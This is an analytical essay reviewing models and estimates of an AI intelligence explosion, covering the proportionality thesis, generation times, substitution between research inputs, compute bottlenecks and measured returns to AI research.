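The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Part of this premise concerns whether machines will use their abilities, and Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that people or machines will choose not to build the next system. The rest is what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% more intelligent designer can build only a 5% more intelligent successor, the series has the ceiling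 just described.

None of the premises specifies how long a generation takes. At two years each, forty-nine generations would take 98 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. Chalmers gets a date by adding the assumption that the machines also get faster. In his example, each generation takes two years of the machine's own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Successive generations therefore take 2, 1, 1/2 and so on calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. The four-year limit comes entirely from the increase in speed, and would be the same if each successor were 1% more intelligent or three times as intelligent.

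### How long the thesis has to hold

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with an example in which a small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what was designed. He suggests that Alan Turing's ability as a designer was not vastly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad answers that this is one observation from one moment. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held in the 1940s and still deny that it would keep holding through many generations of self-improvement. Conditions in the 1940s also favoured the thesis, because computing was new and the easy ideas were still available. Research often gets harder after a good start. Thorstad cites drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than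 one in the 2000s.

He adds that the example switches between intelligence and skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. And if Turing's machine is the evidence of his skill, it seems odd to call the gap between him and an average person small.

A defender of an explosion doesn't have to claim that the thesis holds for all time. Chalmers himself restricts it to a certain type of system and a limited number of generations, as long as these are enough to reach superintelligence. A defender can also make the even weaker claim that progress will be very rapid for a while after AI can contribute to AI research. This needs much less evidence and would preserve most of the reasons for concern about safety, because people would have little time to react whether or not the acceleration lasted.

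How much the retreat helps depends on how quickly the returns fade. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 2% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% and so on). Intelligence then levels off at about 130 times its starting point, passing the hundredfold mark after 144 generations instead of 49. If each gain is 5% smaller than the one before, intelligence levels off at seven times its starting point. The first few generations would not be enough to tell these two cases apart, so Thorstad is right that early success proves little.

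Evidence on whether the thesis holds today can only slightly strengthen or weaken the case for an explosion. Similarly, measurements over a finite stretch cannot on their own confirm or rule out Ord's asymptotes.

### Intelligence has no agreed scale

A 10% gain in intelligence is meaningful only on a scale where percentages make sense. People may agree that one system is more intelligent than another without knowing whether it is 10% more intelligent or twice as intelligent.

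Whether progress in computer chess looks linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 40 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by 26% a year. Ord points out that papers often describe this progress as linear when they could just as well have called it exponential, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of those odds.

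One of Thorstad's arguments has this problem. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, so exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power. For chess, at least, this conclusion depends on measuring progress by ratings rather than by the odds of winning.

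But Thorstad has a good reply. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Growth is easier to establish on a scale that says they did, but each unit of growth is then less impressive. Anyone who uses such a scale has to explain why another millionfold gain would bring extraordinary powers when this one did not.

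The same difficulty affects the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers concedes. If machines gain 10% a generation on one measure, they gain equal amounts on its logarithm, and equal amounts are a shrinking percentage of a growing total. The thesis is then true on one scale and false on the other for the same machines. Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. He also shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It works with any ability, such as programming, that improves the production of more of itself, as long as the abilities people care about rise with it. That makes the argument less vague, but programming ability needs a scale too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the choice of measure among computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to an intelligence explosion.

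Asymptote dates depend less on the choice of measure than growth rates do. In Moravec's equations, knowledge is the logarithm of speed. When 99% of the time to the singularity has passed, speed has grown a hundredfold, while knowledge has risen from 0 to only 4.6. Both go to infinity at the same moment, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without bound when the quantity does. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures that can only go to infinity together. The date of reaching a threshold does depend on the measure when the threshold is a multiple of the present level. Speed grows a thousandfold shortly before the singularity, but a thousandfold gain in knowledge is undefined because knowledge starts from zero.

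Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition of a singularity, infinity in finite time, because people may not agree on which level of intelligence counts as a singularity, and a curve that goes to infinity passes every level they might choose. This works only if other measures rise along with the one that goes to infinity. Ord's counterexample is a system's mean time between failures. If the system stops making mistakes, this measure goes to infinity, but the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is partly like this. It measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind tested. The system might still be unable to learn on the job or to have an original idea.

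### Ability counted as extra researchers

Modellers can avoid needing a scale of intelligence by measuring ability through its effect on research. In their simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden treat an improvement in ability as equivalent to an increase in the number of researchers working in parallel. They measure the improvement by how many of the old AI researchers it would take to make progress as fast as the new ones.

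The parallel penalty sets the exchange rate. If more able researchers make progress *q* times as fast, the equivalent number of old ones is larger by a factor of

q^(1/λ)

With λ = 0.5, researchers who are good enough to double the speed of progress count as four times as many standard researchers. This conversion lets a single quantity, *A*, cover gains in both efficiency and ability, so the simple model can still treat research labour as computing multiplied by *A*. *A* now measures how many standard researchers the laboratory's software is worth, rather than efficiency alone.

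The method assumes that such an exchange rate exists, which may be false for the hardest problems. If Turing could design a computer and an average person could not, then perhaps no number of average people working side by side could have done it either, and the formula would have no answer. Solomonoff raised the same doubt about his own model in a short afterthought, whose motto was that two experts in one head are better than two in one room. Scientists share ideas through speech, which is slow and leaves out much of their thinking, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to be worth much more than *n* scientists, and thought he might have overestimated how large a machine would need to be to match the whole scientific community.

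The answer is also very sensitive to λ. Researchers who make progress ten times as fast are equivalent to 27 times as many researchers if λ is 0.7, 100 times as many if it is 0.5, and more than 2,000 times as many if it is 0.3. Economists estimate λ from human research, where teams have rarely grown a thousandfold while everything else stayed the same, so using the estimate for large conversions means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

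Using the converted *A* in a power law assumes that researchers' ability keeps improving in step with *A*. An early doubling of *A* might make researchers much more able, while a later one might only make them cheaper to run. Both can count as doublings after the conversion, but the conversion cannot show how much work the next doubling will take. The proportionality thesis raises the same question, which here is a question about β.

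### How short a round can get

In Moravec's equations, each improvement starts helping with the next as soon as it appears. Real improvements arrive in rounds, and whether a curve can reach infinity depends on the length of a round, which is Ord's generation time.

If each round adds *A*² to the level *A*, which starts at 1, and every round takes a year, then *A* rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This is faster than any exponential growth, and the doubling time falls from a year to less than five weeks over that period. Yet *A* is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², *A* goes to infinity after one year.

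Doubling times may shrink towards zero because rounds are getting shorter or because each round achieves more. Only shorter rounds can produce an asymptote, so shrinking doubling times don't prove that one is approaching. Ord suggests that policymakers could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Under his theorem, progress that comes in rounds has an asymptote if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains in *A* add up to infinity. Rounds of 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on meet the first condition, since they add up to four years. Rounds of 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on do not, because their total grows without limit even though the rounds shrink towards zero.

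The table shows how this affects the dates if speed doubles in every round. In the third row, which combines Ord's floor with Thorstad's arithmetic, nine-tenths of a two-year round shrinks by half each time, and the remaining tenth, about ten weeks, stays the same length.

| Length of successive rounds (years) | Thousandfold gain after | Millionfold gain after | Billionfold gain after | Infinity after |
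|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 … | 5.9 years | 7.2 years | 8.0 years | never |
| 2, 1.1, 0.65, 0.43 … towards 0.2 | 5.6 years | 7.6 years | 9.6 years | never |
| always 2 | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years | never |

The second and third rows have no asymptote, but they reach a thousandfold gain less than two years after the first row does. Growth stays faster than exponential in the second row, while in the third it settles into an exponential that doubles every ten weeks. A forecaster using the first row would therefore make only a small error in estimating when AI would become a thousand times faster, even if the predicted asymptote were wrong.

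A process with an asymptote can grow more slowly for decades than one without. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies *A* by 2^A. In the second, the *n*th round takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, but adds only 1/n to *A*. By the theorem, only the second process has an asymptote. If both start at *A* = 1, the first reaches a number more than 600 digits long in just over two years. The second takes about nine years to grow tenfold and 63 to grow a hundredfold, and it goes to infinity after a little more than a century.

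Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make rounds arbitrarily short. Some kinds of feedback, such as an AI system rewriting the software around its model, take seconds, but they are a small part of what makes a better AI researcher and would soon stop producing gains on their own. Finding a better way to train a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. AI might shorten all of these by a large factor, but each probably has a minimum length.

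Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress starts as an exponential at human speed, then accelerates while AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress would continue as a much steeper exponential until *A* approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Ord still sees cause for concern without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further feedback, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. A threshold expected in thirty years would arrive in three.

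## Progress that needs both number and quality

Making research ten times faster makes progress ten times faster only if thinking is the main limit on progress. Two views of growth disagree about whether it is. In one, individual cognitive ability is by far the tightest limit. Tools, energy and factories also matter, but people would soon have better ones if they were smarter. Once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking, this limit disappears, and the economy might double in months or weeks.

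In the other view, cognitive ability is one of many limits on progress, which depends on people and on many tools that help make one another. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, and engineers use them to design almost everything. Yet the world economy grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s, down from more than 5% in the 1960s. On this view, further gains in machine thinking will affect growth just as gradually. A defender of the first view can reply that computers have so far taken over only some of the thinking, and that people still had to do the rest at human speed.

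The models in this section lie between these extremes. Each model's position depends mostly on how well more of one ingredient can make up for a lack of another.

### Substitutes and complements

Let *N* be the number of researchers and *Q* their quality, both set to 1 today. If number and quality are substitutes, more of one makes up for less of the other:

effective research = N × Q

If they are complements, the scarcer one sets the pace:

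effective research = the smaller of N and Q

| | *N* | *Q* | As substitutes | As complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many researchers, no better than before | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Five times as many, twice as good | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The idea production function treats the number and quality of researchers as substitutes, because it adds all researchers into a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

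The choice can decide whether there is an asymptote. Suppose that *N* rises as the power *a* of the technology level, and *Q* as the power *b*. Then

substitutes: s = λ(a + b) − β

complements: s = λ × (the smaller of a and b) − β

With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0.5, *s* is 0.4 for substitutes and −0.2 for complements. If technology starts growing at 10% a year, the curve goes to infinity after 25 years for substitutes and never does for complements.

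Most real cases are less extreme than taking "the smaller of the two". Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines output. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and if one stays fixed, output has a ceiling no matter how much the other grows. The product N × Q corresponds to σ = 1, where the ceiling disappears. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes in the economists' stricter sense, and output can grow on one of them alone.

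### The tasks left to people

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to tasks. In their model, production takes many complementary tasks, which machines take over one at a time. Automated tasks get cheap, so the tasks left to people make up more and more of the total cost. Growth then depends on the tasks that haven't sped up, which economists call the Baumol effect. If AI writes a laboratory's code in seconds but people still choose the projects, choosing projects soon takes up nearly all the time. This is why the three economists emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

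Tadepalli uses the same structure for AI research and reaches a milder condition. Some tasks can remain with people forever, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. The model keeps the number of human researchers, *H*, and the number of chips fixed, and AI can improve in two ways:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The rest, *u*, is the share that only people can do, and it shrinks as the power μ of the technology level: u = A^(−μ).
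- *Efficiency* is how much work one unit of computing gets done on the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency times the number of chips gives the supply of AI labour, *X*, measured in human researchers. It rises as the power η of the technology level.

The laboratory puts its people and chips wherever they add most. Its total research then has two ceilings:

research ≤ H + X

research ≤ H / u^(1/(1−σ))

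*H* + *X* is everyone at work. The other ceiling is what the laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour, when all its people have moved to the tasks that only they can do. If a tenth of the tasks are left to people and σ = 0, this ceiling is tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. With σ = 0.5 it is a hundredfold, because the laboratory can partly make up for scarce human work with more of everything else.

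*X* could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more. Such companies employ thousands of people. The table applies Tadepalli's equations to a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and σ = 0.5.

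| AI labour (in researchers) | Tasks only people can do | Total research (in researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 93,000 |
| 1 billion | 10% | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 926,000 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 1,001,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 990 million |

With a tenth of the tasks left to people, a thousand times as much AI labour increases research by only 8%. Greater capability also adds little once most tasks are automated. Cutting the human share of tasks from 1% to 0.01% again increases research by only 8%, because the same number of AI researchers, running on the same chips, must cover more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add researchers. When capability and efficiency improve together, as in the last row, research grows about a thousandfold.

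As technology advances, the acceleration exponent therefore settles at

s = λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ)) − β

This is the formula for complements again, with efficiency as number and capability as quality. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

Part of the objection about the students still holds, however. Within a single task, the model treats an AI that does excellent work as equivalent to one that does adequate work more efficiently. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient at choosing them. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which other forecasters consider important.

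### Whether AI improves fast enough on both counts

To test the two conditions, Tadepalli compares the growth of efficiency and capability with the growth of research staff. Staff at leading laboratories has doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. Efficiency has doubled about every 9 months, which is 1.07 doublings for each doubling of research effort. The condition requires more than 1, so efficiency barely meets it.

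That rate is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to a study of the price of getting open models to answer graduate-level science questions, which finds that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another study finds a factor of 2.7 a year for training language models. A third, which counts only improvements that help models of every size, finds a factor of 2.6 over eleven years.

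Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks that records which of them AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The calculation has three steps:

1. It assumes that long tasks get rarer in a regular way, so that each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The estimate is 60%.
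2. It credits 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing, which an explosion on fixed chips would not have.
3. It takes σ = 0.61 from an economic model of automation, since nobody has measured σ for research tasks.

The result is 3.45, far above the 1 required. The 60% is shaky, though, because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Applied to all tasks longer than one hour, the same method gives 30%, which would lower the result to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

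Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

| Fast enough for an explosion | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The share is near half because the weaker of the two returns has a median of 0.99, almost at the threshold. A modest change in the efficiency estimate would change the share substantially. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%.

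An explosion in this sense could also be slow. Suppose λ is 1 and technology starts out growing at its recent rate. If the weaker returns are 1.07, the formula puts the asymptote about 17 years away. If they are 2.21, the top of the simulation's 95% range, the asymptote is about one year away. Both count as explosions in the simulation.

### Whether experiments limit research

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers. Real laboratories also need chips for experiments, because the only sure way to find out whether a new training method works is to train an AI system with it. If every idea needs a test that uses many chips, a million AI researchers could be waiting for the same chips.

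Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace research labour in the idea production function with a combination of labour, *L*, and computing for experiments, *K*:

research effort = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of computing, and σ now measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. With *K* fixed and AI doing all the thinking, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

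| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

A β below zero means ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed team of people would then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if thinking and experiments are complements, better software alone almost certainly can't produce an asymptote.

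The middle row's condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) puts the weight of computing at about two-thirds. At that weight, λ/β would have to exceed 3, and only the upper ends of published ranges reach that value.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changes in wages and computing prices between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose while computing got much cheaper, and the companies bought much more computing per employee. The size of that response gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which makes labor and computing clear substitutes.

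But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to their size was getting more expensive even though each calculation cost less. When the two economists counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

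Both estimates are weak evidence. They rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

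Even if thinking and experiments are complements, the ceiling on progress may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's chips, giving the two inputs equal weight. The table converts its figures to σ.

| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
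| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's speed. Forethought considers a ceiling below ten times implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early, think of better ideas and improve every part of the software, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if a company's typical researchers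 were all as good as its best.

The ceilings also depend on today's mix of people and chips being balanced. If one person had all of a laboratory's chips, the same formula with σ = 0.83 would imply that adding researchers could never make progress more than 32 times as fast. A real laboratory with thousands of researchers has probably passed that limit already. If laboratories today have too few researchers for their chips, the true ceilings are higher than those in the table.

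The two sides disagree most about how large a useful experiment has to be. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If those experiments are still informative, both inputs grow with *A* and the bottleneck largely disappears. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, efficiency doesn't help, because the largest models grow to use up the gain.

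Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run far fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, because at that value extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because laboratories were hiring quickly over the same period.

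Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and AI might find better ways to do it. They add that training data could also become scarce, since the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and costly tests in the real world.

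Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of computing would matter little in the early stages of an explosion. Whether the effect is small is a matter of judgement, because with a thousand times as much labour and the same chips, Forethought's formula makes progress about 10 times as fast if σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ = 1. With a hundred thousand times as much labour, the figures are 20 and 316. Forethought gives a very tentative 10–40% chance that software could increase effective training computing at least a hundred-thousandfold in under a year without more hardware.

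### Research sectors that help one another

All of these models hold the number of chips fixed, but over several years AI could help people design and make better chips, which would run more AI researchers. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Two sectors can then produce explosive growth together even if growth in each would die out on its own.

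A version with two sectors shows how. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the strength of each sector's feedback on itself, measured like the returns to research, so that a sector needs more than 1 to accelerate alone. Let *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₁ be how strongly each sector helps the other, on the same scale. If both sectors fall short of 1, growth is explosive when

c₁₂ × c₂₁ > (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

For example, if software has 0.95, hardware has 0.5 and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.025, so growth is explosive. If software has 0.8 instead, the right side rises to 0.1 and growth is not explosive. The closer software is to explosive growth on its own, the less help it needs from the rest of the economy.

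In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also multiply the strengths of the links around each loop. They roughly calculate that the loops are getting stronger but are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues read Davidson and his co-authors as showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. They caution that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

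In one simulation by Davidson and his co-authors, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes this level of automation, so it doesn't estimate when AI will be able to do all software research. How long a model of this kind takes to reach a singularity depends on how much of each sector's research AI does, how quickly ideas run out in each sector, how much progress in one sector helps the others, and how fast technology is growing at the start.

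The rate at which ideas run out is particularly uncertain because economists infer it by comparing the growth of technology with the growth in the number of researchers. Tadepalli notes that Davidson and his co-authors took their figure for the growth of software researchers, 110% a year, from their calibration rather than from a count of people. Tadepalli puts the growth of research and engineering staff across the sector at about 23% a year. If that were the right measure, the same progress in software would imply returns to research more than three times as high, and a shorter wait for a singularity.

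## How strong the feedback has been measured to be

Economists cannot observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate λ/β, the returns to research, from how fast a field's technology has improved and how fast its research effort has grown. For AI software, both growth rates are uncertain enough that estimates of λ/β fall on either side of 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Suppose a field has improved at a steady percentage rate for decades while its research staff kept growing. In the idea production function, the extra staff push the growth rate up by λ times their own growth rate, and the scarcity of ideas pulls it down by β times the growth rate of technology. Since the growth rate has not changed, the two must cancel out:

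λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, the source of the eight-month example, applies this to algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the growth in American programming jobs, which increased about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, and in computer science degrees, which increased 20- to 25-fold. These increases come to roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives returns of about 4, a result they advise treating with particular caution.

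Headcount is a poor measure of research effort. Counted in doublings, returns are 4.4 using the jobs series and 3.4 using the series for bachelor's degrees. Neither series shows how many people were trying to improve algorithms, or how good they were. Hours of work would be a better measure, but few projects record them. METR tried to reconstruct them for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, so a list of successful improvements would leave out most of the work.

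The choice of output matters even more. Nearly half of the algorithm classes hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. With effort growing at 7%, returns are close to zero for the first group and above 10 for the second.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the formula also assumes steady growth. If progress is speeding up, the extra researchers are more than making up for the scarcity of ideas, so λ/β must be higher than the ratio of the growth rates. The method therefore underestimates λ/β during an acceleration, when people most want to use it.

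### The record outside AI

The usual historical baseline is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research effort produces, has fallen in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that steady growth needs ever more research effort or, in the terms used here, that β is well above zero.

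Returns can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. The eighteenfold rise in research effort under Moore's Law amounts to about four doublings. There were about 21 doublings for chips over the same period, which gives returns of about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson, of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. It warns that these may be somewhat high.

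Returns to research are lower for the economy as a whole, because income per person has grown more slowly than research effort. For example, if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and income per person by 2%, returns are 0.5. A forecaster who uses the whole economy as the baseline will therefore expect automated research to slow down, while one who uses computer chips will expect it to accelerate.

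### Eth and Davidson's estimates for AI

For software closer to AI, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

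They give the most weight to image recognition, as the field most like frontier AI. Its efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The 90% range for its returns is 0.8 to 2.4, which excludes any error from using headcount. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that returns for language models were at least as high. However, the image figures measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas running more AI researchers on the same chips requires reducing the compute needed to run each one.

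Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. First, better ways of fine-tuning a trained model, giving it tools or making it run faster multiply the gains from better training, which could raise returns by up to a factor of two. Second, new abilities that don't show up as efficiency could plausibly double returns again. These two adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. The third lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing was growing quickly, which let researchers run more experiments and pick the easy ideas at each new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they would lose both advantages.

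Each adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the third alone could lower the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to 0.7. The final range also allows very different outcomes. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the third ends after seven months and the fourth after fifteen. With returns of 2, the curve goes to infinity in less than three and a half months.

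Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it, though they are not confident either way. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is slightly firmer and concludes that acceleration from software alone is more likely than not. Returns below 1 would still allow fast progress after automation. At 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

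### How fast AI software improves

Since that report, researchers have published more estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold gains per year. The lowest, by Gundlach and colleagues, is for pretraining small models. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The highest is for the whole process of building a model.

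They also report that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. For each end of that range, the table shows how many times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β if effort doubles each year | λ/β if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
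| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, language models generally | 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The highest returns in the table are nine times the lowest. Total staff includes people who do no research. Tadepalli puts the growth of research and engineering staff across the sector at 23% a year. If effort grew at only that rate, even the smallest gain in the table would imply returns of about 2.

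If new methods help large models more than small ones, some of the measured gain came from building larger models. Progress at a laboratory with fixed chips would then slow once its models stopped growing.

Estimates of research effort also depend on computing, because laboratories spend money on experiments as well as staff. In 2024, about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development went to work other than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure the growth of effort as the average growth of all inputs, weighted by spending. If staff account for a third of spending and double in number every year, while computing accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold a year, effort grows about 2.8-fold a year. A threefold annual gain in efficiency then implies returns of 1.1, compared with 1.6 if only staff are counted.

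The 1.1 figure is the return when people and chips increase together. Adding AI researchers while the number of chips stays fixed would increase only one of the two, so a return of 1.1 may not be enough for software alone to sustain an acceleration.

### How much better AI helps research

Returns to research cover only part of the loop while people still do much of the work. A laboratory also needs to know how much a better model adds to its research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

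returns to research × extra research effort per unit of AI ability × extra ability per gain in efficiency

One analysis measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Its figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. It takes returns to be 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. To sustain an acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

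A rough calculation from the speed-ups that AI engineers report puts the actual figure at about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, which gives the loop about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is still too weak, though they think it could pass the threshold soon.

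The conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, returns are 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the loop has already passed. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

The 9% figure is no more certain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share is now large, returns are lower than 1, but nobody outside the company knows how large it is. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't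 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

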